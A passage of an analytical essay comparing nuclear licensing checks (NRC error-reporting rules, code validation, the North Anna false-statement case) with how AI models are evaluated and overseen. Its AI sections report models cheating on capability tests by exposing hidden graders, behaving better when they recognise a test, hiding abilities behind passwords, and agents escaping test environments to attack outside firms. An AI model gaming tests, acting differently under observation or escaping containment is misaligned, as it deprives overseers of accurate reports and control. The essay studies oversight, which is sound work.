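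Agreement between the two codes is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Several reactor vendors built their codes from older ones that the NRC had paid for, and most codes rely on many of the same experiments, so two codes can share a bad formula. The NRC's staff also take much of their input from the applicant. If they copy a pump flow that is too high, both calculations will be too optimistic by a similar amount.

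For new reactor types, the NRC also depends on outside help. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, spent four years building the reference models the agency uses to evaluate TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026). A government laboratory can provide knowledge of sodium cooling that the NRC lacks. But the field is small, so the people who worked on the applicant's methods are likely to come from it as well and may share the laboratory's assumptions.

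### Why errors are not allowed to cancel out

Developers keep finding errors in codes after the NRC has accepted them. Section 50.46 requires companies to estimate how much each error changes the peak cladding temperature and to report it. An error that changes the temperature by more than 50 °F is significant, and the company must report it within 30 days, with a proposed schedule for a new analysis or other action. Companies can report smaller errors annually until the sizes of the separate changes total more than 50 °F, at which point the 30-day deadline applies.

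The company has to add the sizes of the corrections, whether each one raises or lowers the temperature. Suppose the accepted calculation gave 2,050 °F and the company then finds two errors. Correcting one raises the temperature by 35 °F, and correcting the other lowers it by 30 °F. The corrected result is 2,055 °F, only 5 °F higher than before and still 145 °F below the limit. But the sizes of the two corrections add up to 65 °F, so the company must report the errors promptly.

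One commenter asked the NRC to let such errors offset each other. The agency refused because it wanted to know about serious faults in the models that companies were using. If errors could cancel, a company that found a 300 °F error and a 290 °F error in the opposite direction could treat the pair as a minor correction. The NRC also rejected a proposal to require prompt reports only for errors that had made the plant look safer than it was. It regarded a major error in either direction as a reason to doubt the whole model.

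Another reason for caution is that the physics differs between accidents, so errors that cancel in one may not cancel in another. If the 35 °F error concerns cooling by steam and the 30 °F error concerns a pump that matters only after a large break, almost the whole 35 °F could remain in a smaller break.

The 50 °F threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Several commenters wanted 100 °F, and the NRC conceded in the Federal Register that its case for 50 °F was "largely judgmental". A low threshold seems reasonable when the main consequence of crossing it is an earlier report. The NRC also tolerated some offsetting errors. In the same 1988 rule, it let companies keep older models whose heat-transfer formula was too optimistic in some conditions, because other assumptions in those models were pessimistic enough to compensate.

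An error smaller than 50 °F can still be urgent. If a plant's calculated temperature is 2,190 °F and a correction adds 15 °F, the result of 2,205 °F is over the limit. The company then has to report the event and propose immediate steps to comply with the rule again.

Errors in a shared design affect more than one company, so a vendor with an approved or certified design must also tell any applicant or licensee that uses the design about them. When GE-Hitachi, a reactor vendor, sought to renew the certification of its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, it had to correct errors in the cooling analysis. The NRC reviewed the corrections under the regulations that applied when it first certified the design in 1997.

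The 2,200 °F limit and the 50 °F threshold were both in force in July 2026, but they may change. In *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents*, the NRC denied a petition to change these analyses, saying it was already addressing emergency cooling in another rulemaking.

### How much evidence a simulation needs

The full process is expensive, and not every simulation needs it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addressed this problem for medical devices in guidance issued in November 2023. The guidance covers simulations based on physics, such as a calculation of the stress in a stent (the small metal tube that holds an artery open), but not machine learning models.

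Under the guidance, a manufacturer first states the question the simulation should help answer and exactly how it will use the result. It then judges the risk of relying on the simulation, which depends on how much weight the simulation has relative to other evidence and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Suppose a manufacturer uses a simulation only to choose which of ten stent sizes to test in the laboratory. A poor simulation might pick the wrong size, but the company would still have some real test results. If the simulation replaced the laboratory tests, nothing else would reveal that the stent breaks after two years. The FDA would then expect much stronger validation, even for the same code.

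The NRC has cited this guidance in support of a proposal to change how it approves calculation methods. Under current rules, a nuclear licensee usually needs the agency's approval before it replaces a method described in its safety analysis, unless the new results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the method for that use. In *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, proposed in July 2026, the agency argues that this requirement discourages licensees from adopting better codes. It proposes instead to approve a licensee's programme for verification, validation and uncertainty. The licensee could then change a method without asking first, if the NRC had approved the programme for that method and the new method passed the programme's tests.

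The FDA's guidance is a good precedent for asking for more evidence when more depends on the simulation, but it doesn't support the rest of the NRC's proposal. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC's chairman, describes the same principle in the NRC's draft guidance and says the change concerns models of low or medium risk. A device manufacturer still submits its evidence for a particular simulation, and FDA reviewers can reject it before the device goes on sale. Under the NRC's proposal, reviewers might see a faulty new method only in a later inspection or audit.

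The agency and its advisers also disagree about who would benefit. The NRC expects the change to be particularly useful for advanced reactors, whose developers have little test data when they apply for a licence and could improve their codes as measurements come in. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thinks these developers may struggle to use it because they have so little data. Established vendors have decades of measurements to check a new method against, and the committee found that the draft guidance was written largely with existing plants in mind. The committee is more convincing about a reactor's first years, when a company has the least data to catch its own mistakes.

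### AI in licensing documents

Companies and laboratories also use AI to prepare the documents that accompany these calculations. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory announced it would use Microsoft's AI tools to draft engineering and safety analysis reports for nuclear licence applications. In October 2026 Bill Gates said TerraPower was using AI to check its plans and designs and to help with paperwork such as NRC permits, Cowboy State Daily reported. Harter told the newspaper that AI could get a document "between 70 and 90% of the way there", and that an expert then had to examine it.

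Text drafted by a language model may be the hardest part to check. A tired engineer's draft often has visible faults, such as a missing table or two figures that don't match. A language model can write a fluent paragraph with a plausible pump flow that appears in no test record, and a reviewer who reads only for sense is unlikely to notice. The company can catch such errors by tracing every number in the draft back to a calculation or measurement, although this uses some of the time the AI saved.

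AI can also become part of the calculation. Researchers at the University of Wyoming and Idaho National Laboratory have a $906,382 federal grant to develop AI-assisted models of how heat moves through nuclear fuel. Project leader Laura de Sousa Oliveira told Cowboy State Daily that the language model would connect established codes, move data between them and catch common errors, without inventing new physics. This restriction is sensible, but moving data can also introduce mistakes, such as putting a Celsius temperature in a field meant for Fahrenheit. If a company used such a system in a pipe-break calculation, the system would be part of the evaluation model, because the definition in section 50.46 includes the handling of input and output, and its mistakes would count towards the 50 °F threshold.

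NRC staff also use AI. In June, Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer, said that AI was shortening licensing reviews (Graham 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). In September, Caroline Carusone, the chief AI officer, said that success would mean inspectors spend less time on administration and reviewers find information faster, "without compromising the quality or independence of our regulatory decisions" (FedScoop, *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*). Searching decades of old documents is a good use of AI, since a reviewer can open the document and check what it says. Relying on an AI summary of an application is riskier, particularly if the applicant used a similar system to write it, because both systems may miss the same gap. The NRC could measure this risk by planting errors in old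 applications and counting how many its reviewers find with and without AI.

A company is responsible for an error that AI introduces into its application. The duty of accuracy in section 50.9 applies to the information a company provides, whoever or whatever drafted it, and the NRC already holds companies responsible for their contractors' mistakes. A company might recover its losses from the software supplier, but it would still have to correct the analysis and face any penalty.

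The NRC took a similar position on reactor calculations after a commenter suggested in 1988 that suppliers of replacement fuel should not have to repeat a full accident analysis when coolant flow had not changed. The agency agreed with the technical point but refused to let suppliers rely on others' analyses. It feared that when somebody discovered an error, it would be unclear who was accountable, and it concluded in the Federal Register that "shared responsibility" for the models behind these analyses would not serve public safety.

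## How checking an AI model differs

Unlike reactor engineers, people who test an AI model can run it thousands of times on the exact task that worries them. But they have nothing like the physics that engineers use to predict what will happen in a case nobody has tried.

### The plant and the model compared

A reactor engineer claims that a measurable quantity stays within a limit, for example that the fuel tubes stay below 2,200 °F after the worst pipe break. An AI developer usually claims either that its model cannot do something dangerous or that it will not. Evidence for the second claim does little to support the first, because a model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still be able to answer them, and some users will search for a wording that gets it to answer.

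Engineers can also extrapolate from accidents staged on the small reactor in Idaho to full-size plants, because the same physical laws apply to both. No comparable theory connects a model's score on 200 chemistry questions with its usefulness in a real laboratory. The most reliable pattern AI researchers have found is that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text, improves fairly smoothly as developers use more data and computing power. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has proposed using perplexity, combined with other evaluations, to set limits on how capable models may become. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity also doesn't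 show whether a model could, for example, break into a hospital's network.

In other ways a model is much easier to check than a plant. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, are stored in files that anyone with access can copy exactly. A tester can put the same question to a thousand copies at once, or return to the same point in a conversation, change one word and try again. A regulator can also compute a hash of the files, a short string of characters that changes if even one digit in the files does. If it records the hash of the model it tested, it can later check whether the company is still running that model.

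The hash covers only the weights. Users interact with a larger system, which also includes the developer's standing instructions to the model, filters that block some requests and answers, and tools such as a web browser. A developer can quickly change any of these without changing the hash. Many testers also never get the files. They use an application programming interface (API), which sends their questions to the developer's servers and returns the answers, so they have to trust the developer about which model is answering.

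A nuclear plant changes slowly after approval, and the operator needs the NRC's permission for some of the changes. Developers often replace an AI model within months, and anyone who downloads published weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. A careful evaluation can therefore be out of date before the evaluators finish writing it up.

| | Nuclear plant | AI model |
|---|---|---|
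| What the company claims | A temperature, pressure or dose stays within a limit | The model cannot do something dangerous, or will not do it |
| What supports extrapolation | Physical laws, and codes that developers have validated against experiments | Trends in overall performance, but no theory of particular abilities |
| Whether the tested object is the one in use | Usually not: engineers test scale models and parts, and inspectors compare the plant with the drawings | It can be an exact copy, but instructions, filters and tools may differ |
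| Whether it changes after approval | Slowly, under rules on modifications | Often, and usually without anyone's permission |
| Whether it can react to the test | No, although staff may prepare equipment for a scheduled test | Yes, if the model picks up signs of a test |
| What access the checker needs | Drawings, calculations, test records and the site | Weights, a version without refusals, the model's written reasoning, and training and usage records |

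### Why a failed test does not prove that an ability is absent

A pump that delivers too little water in a properly run test is too weak, but a model that fails to write a working cyberattack may have failed only because the test was weak. The model might have refused, run out of time, misunderstood a clumsy instruction, or lacked a tool that a real attacker would have. Elicitation is the effort testers make to remove such obstacles and bring out the model's full ability.

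The number of attempts alone can change a test's result. Suppose a model solves a hacking task on 5% of its attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who lets it try ten times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, has about a 40% chance of success.

Testers can elicit more of a model's abilities by training it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. They then trained the models further without the password, and a few good examples of the task were often enough to restore the full ability. This suggests that testers who can retrain a model have a good chance of finding hidden abilities. But the researchers had planted these abilities and knew how to demonstrate them. Testers looking for a skill that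 no human has mastered would have no good examples to train with.

Even when a test draws out a model's full abilities, the result depends on how the testers score it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

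GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model concealed code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

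METR normally counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted those attempts as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. When it excluded them, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a narrower range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

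A company could publish the 11.3 to look cautious or the 270 to impress investors, both from the same test. The right choice depends partly on the reader's concern. Someone hiring the model as a programmer should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about hacking has reason to count some of it as skill, since a model that digs out hidden source code has done roughly what a hacker does. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

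### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a developer sends its model 3,000 requests for help with a dangerous pathogen, and the model and its filters block them all. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If it were 0.1%, the chance of blocking all 3,000 would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 0.1%. When no test fails, testers can quickly estimate this upper bound by dividing 3 by the number of tests. Reactor engineers use similar arithmetic when they run an accident code 59 times.

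A 0.1% upper bound on the failure rate still allows up to 10,000 failures over ten million uses. To lower the bound to one failure in ten million uses, the developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

Nuclear engineers have to deal with rare failures too, but they can often multiply small probabilities. If each of two independent pumps fails once in 1,000 starts, both fail together about once in a million, and nobody needs to run a million tests to show it. AI developers can also stack defences, such as a model that refuses and a filter that catches what the model lets through. But the two may be far from independent. The filter is often a language model itself, and a request written in an obscure code might fool both. (Pumps have a version of this problem, for instance if the same mechanic has misassembled both.)

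The bound also assumes that the 3,000 tests were independent. If the developer wrote 30 requests and then reworded each one 100 times, the evidence may be worth little more than 30 tests, which give an upper bound of nearly 10%.

Tests of an AI model have to resemble how people will use it. Testers learn little from a sample of ordinary requests about how the model will handle people who are trying to break it, since those people choose their wording, learn from each refusal and share what works. Even with a fixed success rate of 0.1% per attempt, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

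### Models that recognise the test

Tests can also differ from real use in ways the model may notice. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Tests often contain clues, such as a company with an invented name, unusually tidy files, or a password left where a misbehaving model would look for it. If the model behaves better when it notices these clues, the results may not show how it behaves in real use.

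*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both and asked models to judge how likely each was to be a test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the study shows that a model can spot a test when prompted, but not whether it does so unprompted.

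Other measurements come from what models write unprompted. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model had mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This is stronger evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour than the 13% figure, which may include remarks that had no effect on what the model did and miss cases where it acted differently without comment.

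A model's ability to recognise tests can also make it hard to tell whether training has improved its behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they found that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned a test, so they couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from recognising tests.

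By 2026, models' awareness of being tested was interfering with outside evaluations. Anthropic reported in February that Apollo had seen so much evaluation awareness in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In June, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could catch such behaviour. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

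### The Volkswagen precedent

Regulators have dealt before with a product that could detect when it was being tested. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that detected an official emissions test. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's Air Resources Board relied on laboratory tests, in which the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. Software can easily detect such a test, because the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds for several miles and nobody turns the steering wheel.

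Volkswagen's engine software compared readings such as the steering angle, speed, running time and air pressure with those a test would produce. If they matched, the software ran the emissions controls at full strength, and the car met the limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. On the road, the software turned the controls down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen's engineers had not managed to build a diesel engine that met both the strict American limit and the company's other design goals.

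A study meant to show that diesel cars could run cleanly on American roads exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University in 2013 to measure three cars. The engineers put portable instruments in the cars and drove them around California, and took a Volkswagen Passat to Seattle and back. The Passat emitted roughly 5 to 20 times the limit and a Volkswagen Jetta 15 to 35 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed tests on rollers in the Air Resources Board's laboratory.

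After the researchers published their results in 2014, the regulators asked Volkswagen to explain them. The company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update. According to the statement of facts in its later plea agreement, Volkswagen had by then used software updates to make its cars detect the steering angle, so that they could recognise a test more precisely. The Air Resources Board tested updated cars and found that their road emissions were still too high. The regulators then made clear that they would not certify the 2016 models without a proper explanation, and Volkswagen confessed in September 2015.

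Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. It paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. It had already agreed in a 2016 settlement to spend up to $14.7 billion to buy back or repair cars, compensate their owners and fund environmental projects. By 2020 the company put the total worldwide cost at more than €30 billion.

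Researchers exposed the software by taking a measurement in normal use and comparing it with the official result. More tests on the rollers would not have revealed it, however many were run. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a road test is a large set of records of what it did for real users, but the developer holds those records, and privacy law restricts who may read them. The regulators also got their confession by threatening to withhold a certificate, which most AI regulators cannot do.

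Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests on purpose, and investigators could find their emails. An AI model, however, may learn to recognise tests as a by-product of training, without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it. The company can then submit an inaccurate safety document even though nobody lied.

### What a regulator can demand

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a regulator the access it would need. The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

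Under Article 2, the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline for access. The decision can also set minimum speeds, so that a developer can't comply by providing a connection too slow to run thousands of tests. The Commission can ask for API access, internal access, the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and can ask to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can also demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

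These powers address the weaknesses of ordinary testing quite well. Officials can use the weights to take a fingerprint of the model, then use their access to the servers to check that the public is using the same one. They could repeat Anthropic's experiment by changing the system's state to suppress the patterns associated with recognising a test. They could also retrain a copy to remove its refusals.

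The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging of the officials' work, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer that could read the test questions might train its next model to answer them safely without making its answers to similar questions safer. This could happen by accident if the logs ended up in its training data.

Under Article 2, the access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so a developer can argue that an API would be enough. The article also doesn't mention training data or records of real use, although employee-level access could cover both and the Commission can request documents under a separate power.

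Finding qualified people may be harder than getting access. The Commission can appoint independent experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. Organisations such as METR and Apollo learned much of what they know by working with developers. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but the Commission must weigh their experience against their independence.

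### What testers have had in practice

Most testing so far has depended on the developer's consent. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, versions of its models that do not refuse requests and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards. Ordinary users could not get this access, which is good for testing whether filters work, but the institute has no legal power to require it again.

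The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was disrupted in spring 2026. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 commentary by a former White House staffer, says that senior officials dismissed a newly hired head of the centre within days. It also relays a second-hand report that the rest of the staff were under an order to stop work for much of the period after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the government. If that report is right, the government's own testers were idle when officials were deciding which models the public could use.

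Private testers have had more time with the models, but on the developers' terms. For its June evaluation, METR had API access to GPT-5.6 Sol and to a version without the usual safeguards. It could also see the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says that OpenAI was checking for confidential information and that the review changed none of the report's conclusions. It also warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, and that the public should not mistake the arrangement for formal oversight.

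METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, got deeper access between 21 July and 11 August, when each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad, redacted summary. The evaluators were not free to disclose the redacted material on their own. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

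In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise of outside evaluators with employee-level access. In November OpenAI announced narrower agreements with Apollo, METR and two research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and intermediate versions of models.

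Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They can examine only agreed models, periods and questions, and talk only to employees OpenAI has approved (Infobae, *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan*, 2026). OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to hide a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

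Transluce's six-week assessment at OpenAI was due to start in early December. Transluce will take no payment and will report which of its requests for access OpenAI refused. But it discloses in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

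Anthropic's agreement with METR appears to be broader. Anthropic gives METR staff "employee-like access" to offices, internal tools and systems, and tells its employees to share information except in certain categories, such as the design of the models, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The exception for model design protects the company's most valuable secrets, but it also covers any design change that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, which an evaluator would want to know about.

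NRC auditors keep most of what they read confidential too, but an applicant who refuses to show them a calculation may not get a licence. If OpenAI refuses to show Transluce a document, Transluce can complain to OpenAI's executives and to the safety committee of the foundation that controls the company, and then mention the refusal in its report.

### Safety cases for AI

Several of these assessors will check claims from safety cases, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

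OpenAI proposed extending the idea to training itself after its agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked outside companies. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 28 September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that score well. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

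The argument would rest on three groups of safeguards. Developers would correct tasks that reward cheating, isolate the model from outside systems and monitor what it does. They would track how often models recognise tests and set a threshold at which such recognition blocks further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key*. They would also store records of the agents' actions that nobody, including an agent, could alter. The guidelines do not cover releasing a model or using it inside the company.

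OpenAI also proposes sensible checks on the people who write its safety case. The Chinese financial journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a colleague who did not help write the case would look for holes in it and write a dissenting report, which the training team would have to answer. Such a report might have helped with the Nimrod safety case. Each senior leader reviewing OpenAI's case could veto the training run, and the company would pause the affected training if someone found a new flaw that undermined the case. Auditors would get enough access to verify the argument.

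But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning on its most advanced models on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines. No law required it to show an outsider a safety case first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has now introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It names an internal advisory group and the foundation's safety committee as the bodies that review or oversee these decisions. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and called for the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

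A safety case for training also has a problem that a reactor's does not, because its authors must finish it before the model exists and can't test abilities the model has yet to acquire. It therefore has to rely on isolation and monitoring, which is probably an advantage because experts can test both. They can attack an isolated computer system from the inside to see whether they get out, much as engineers pressurise a containment building to see whether it leaks. To test the monitors, experts can plant examples of misbehaviour and count how many are caught.

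How much an outsider can check today depends on the claim. Anyone with an account can test whether a released model refuses dangerous requests, and can disprove a developer's claim that it does by finding a wording that gets the model to comply. Independent testers can also show that a released model has an ability its developer denied. Confirming that an ability is absent is much harder, particularly if they cannot retrain the model or see its reasoning.

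Apollo's pilot covers four claims about OpenAI's models: training did not encourage them to subvert human control, strong tests do not provoke them to try, they have not tried during use inside OpenAI, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. An outsider without an agreement with OpenAI can examine only the second claim, and only for released models. To check the others, Apollo needs training records, internal logs and raw reasoning, all of which OpenAI selects or approves.

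Some claims still rest almost entirely on the developer's word. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published perplexity figures for its models come from internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. The public also cannot confirm that a paused training run stayed paused, that the model on the servers is the one the evaluators tested, or that OpenAI has cut its training computers off from the internet. With the access listed in Article 2, the European Commission could check within days which model is on the servers, and an inspector with a network cable could begin checking whether the training computers are cut off from the internet.

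## When an error or omission becomes a violation

A wrong number in a safety analysis is not necessarily a violation. The NRC has been deciding such cases for about 50 years. Its enforcement officers have to determine whether the company had a duty to supply the information, whether the information was wrong or incomplete, whether it was material, what the company knew, and whether and when the company corrected it.

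A company violates section 50.9, the duty of accuracy, if it was required to give the NRC accurate information and supplied something materially wrong or incomplete. What the company knew and how quickly it corrected the mistake mostly affect how the NRC responds to the violation. Many of these rules go back to a dispute over a geological fault in Virginia.

### The fault at North Anna

In the late 1960s the Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) sought permission to build four reactors at North Anna, in Louisa County. In February 1970 a local geology professor told VEPCO's resident engineer that there was serious faulting at the site. A fault is a fracture along which rock has moved, and if the rock can move again, it may cause an earthquake beneath the plant. The engineer did not see why the faulting mattered and did not tell his superiors, according to Environmental Law Reporter's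 *VEPCO at Fault* (1975).

On 30 April 1973 VEPCO filed its final safety analysis report for the first two reactors. The company wrote in the report that "faulting of rock at this site is neither known nor is it suspected". VEPCO had begun its own study of the fault about a week earlier.

That August a citizens' group, the North Anna Environmental Coalition, asked the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, to reopen the licensing proceedings. VEPCO, independent geologists and government officials investigated and confirmed that a fault ran through the excavations for all four reactors. In June 1974 the commission decided that the fault was inactive and posed no threat to the public, and let construction continue.

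A separate case concerned VEPCO's statements to the regulator. Section 50.9 did not exist yet, so the case was decided under section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the regulator revoke a licence for "any material false statement" in an application. The Coalition alleged 24 false statements, and the parties agreed to reduce the number to 19. In 1975 a licensing board, a three-member panel that decides such disputes, found that VEPCO had made 12 material false statements and fined it $60,000. The board also ordered the company to examine its management and contracts, and rejected its plan to charge the fine to its customers.

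On appeal, the NRC's commissioners upheld only seven of the findings and cut the fine to $32,500. VEPCO then asked a federal court to overturn the penalty, while the Coalition complained that it was far too mild. The Fourth Circuit upheld the commissioners' order in full in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978).

The penalty stood even though the regulator had found the site safe. The court treated the safety of the site and the truth of VEPCO's statements as separate matters, and I think it was right. The geological fault at the site turned out to be harmless, but the regulator could establish that only by studying it. If a company could keep quiet about any hazard that later proved harmless, it would in effect be deciding for itself which hazards were harmless, which is the regulator's job.

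### Who owes the duty

Section 50.9 binds companies that hold a licence or have applied for one. This leaves out some firms whose work affects safety. For example, a vendor may not need a licence to ask the NRC to approve a topical report. This is a technical document on one subject, such as an accident code, that licensees can later cite in their own applications.

James Lieberman petitioned the NRC in 2013 to extend the duty to everyone who seeks its approval. The NRC agreed in *Requirement To Submit Complete and Accurate Information* (2015) that the issues he raised had merit, but it later dropped the idea. RadWaste Monitor reported that the NRC had found only one case of a topical report containing safety-significant bad information that an earlier rule had not dealt with. The NRC may have missed other cases, because its reviewers check only a sample of what they receive.

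Part 53, the NRC's newer, optional licensing framework for advanced reactors, extends the duty to provide complete and accurate information to companies that hold or seek approval for a standard design (eCFR, *§ 53.070 Completeness and accuracy of information*, as of June 2026). The standard of accuracy is the same as in the older rules.

### Wrong or incomplete

VEPCO's sentence about faulting was plainly wrong, but it was harder to decide whether an omission could also be a false statement. VEPCO had twice failed to present evidence of suspected faulting at public hearings, and it had not handed over reports by its geology consultant. The commissioners decided that silence on "issues of major importance to licensing decisions" could be a material false statement, and the court agreed. Otherwise a company could leave its worst test result out of a report, as long as everything in the report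 was true.

The NRC applied this rule to many subjects besides geology. In 1986 its chairman sent Congress a list of its false-statement cases (Zech, 1986). In 1984 the NRC cited Pacific Gas & Electric, which was building the Diablo Canyon plant in California, for not telling a licensing board about an audit of a contractor's quality assurance while the board was gathering evidence on that subject. The same year, it cited the builder of the Perry plant in Ohio for an incomplete answer about its use of herbicides, which could affect an endangered species. NRC staff had relied on the answer in their environmental statement, and the company had not corrected them.

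Expert opinions are harder to classify as true or false. The commissioners cleared VEPCO of two charges concerning its consultant's opinion because the consultant had sincerely held it and the investigations behind it were neither inadequate nor negligent. The Coalition worried that, after this decision, an expert opinion could never count as a false statement. The Fourth Circuit read the decision more narrowly and saw no sign that the NRC would excuse an opinion the expert did not hold, or a false statement of fact disguised as an opinion.

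If a geologist studies a fault properly but wrongly concludes that it has not moved for a million years, her client has probably not made a false statement. But the client does make a false statement if it writes that there is no fault, regardless of what she thinks about the fault's age.

### Material to whom?

The commissioners held that information is material if a reasonable member of the NRC's staff should consider it in doing his job, whether or not anyone actually does. The licensing board had rejected VEPCO's argument that a statement could be material only if an official had relied on it or the staff would have acted differently had they known the truth. Under VEPCO's test, a company could escape a penalty for a false report because the official who received it hadn't read it.

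The Coalition wanted the board to judge importance from an ordinary citizen's viewpoint, but the board chose a technical expert's. This was more workable because an ordinary reader might skip a table of pump flows that a reactor engineer would study closely, and might be alarmed by a harmless crack in a car park.

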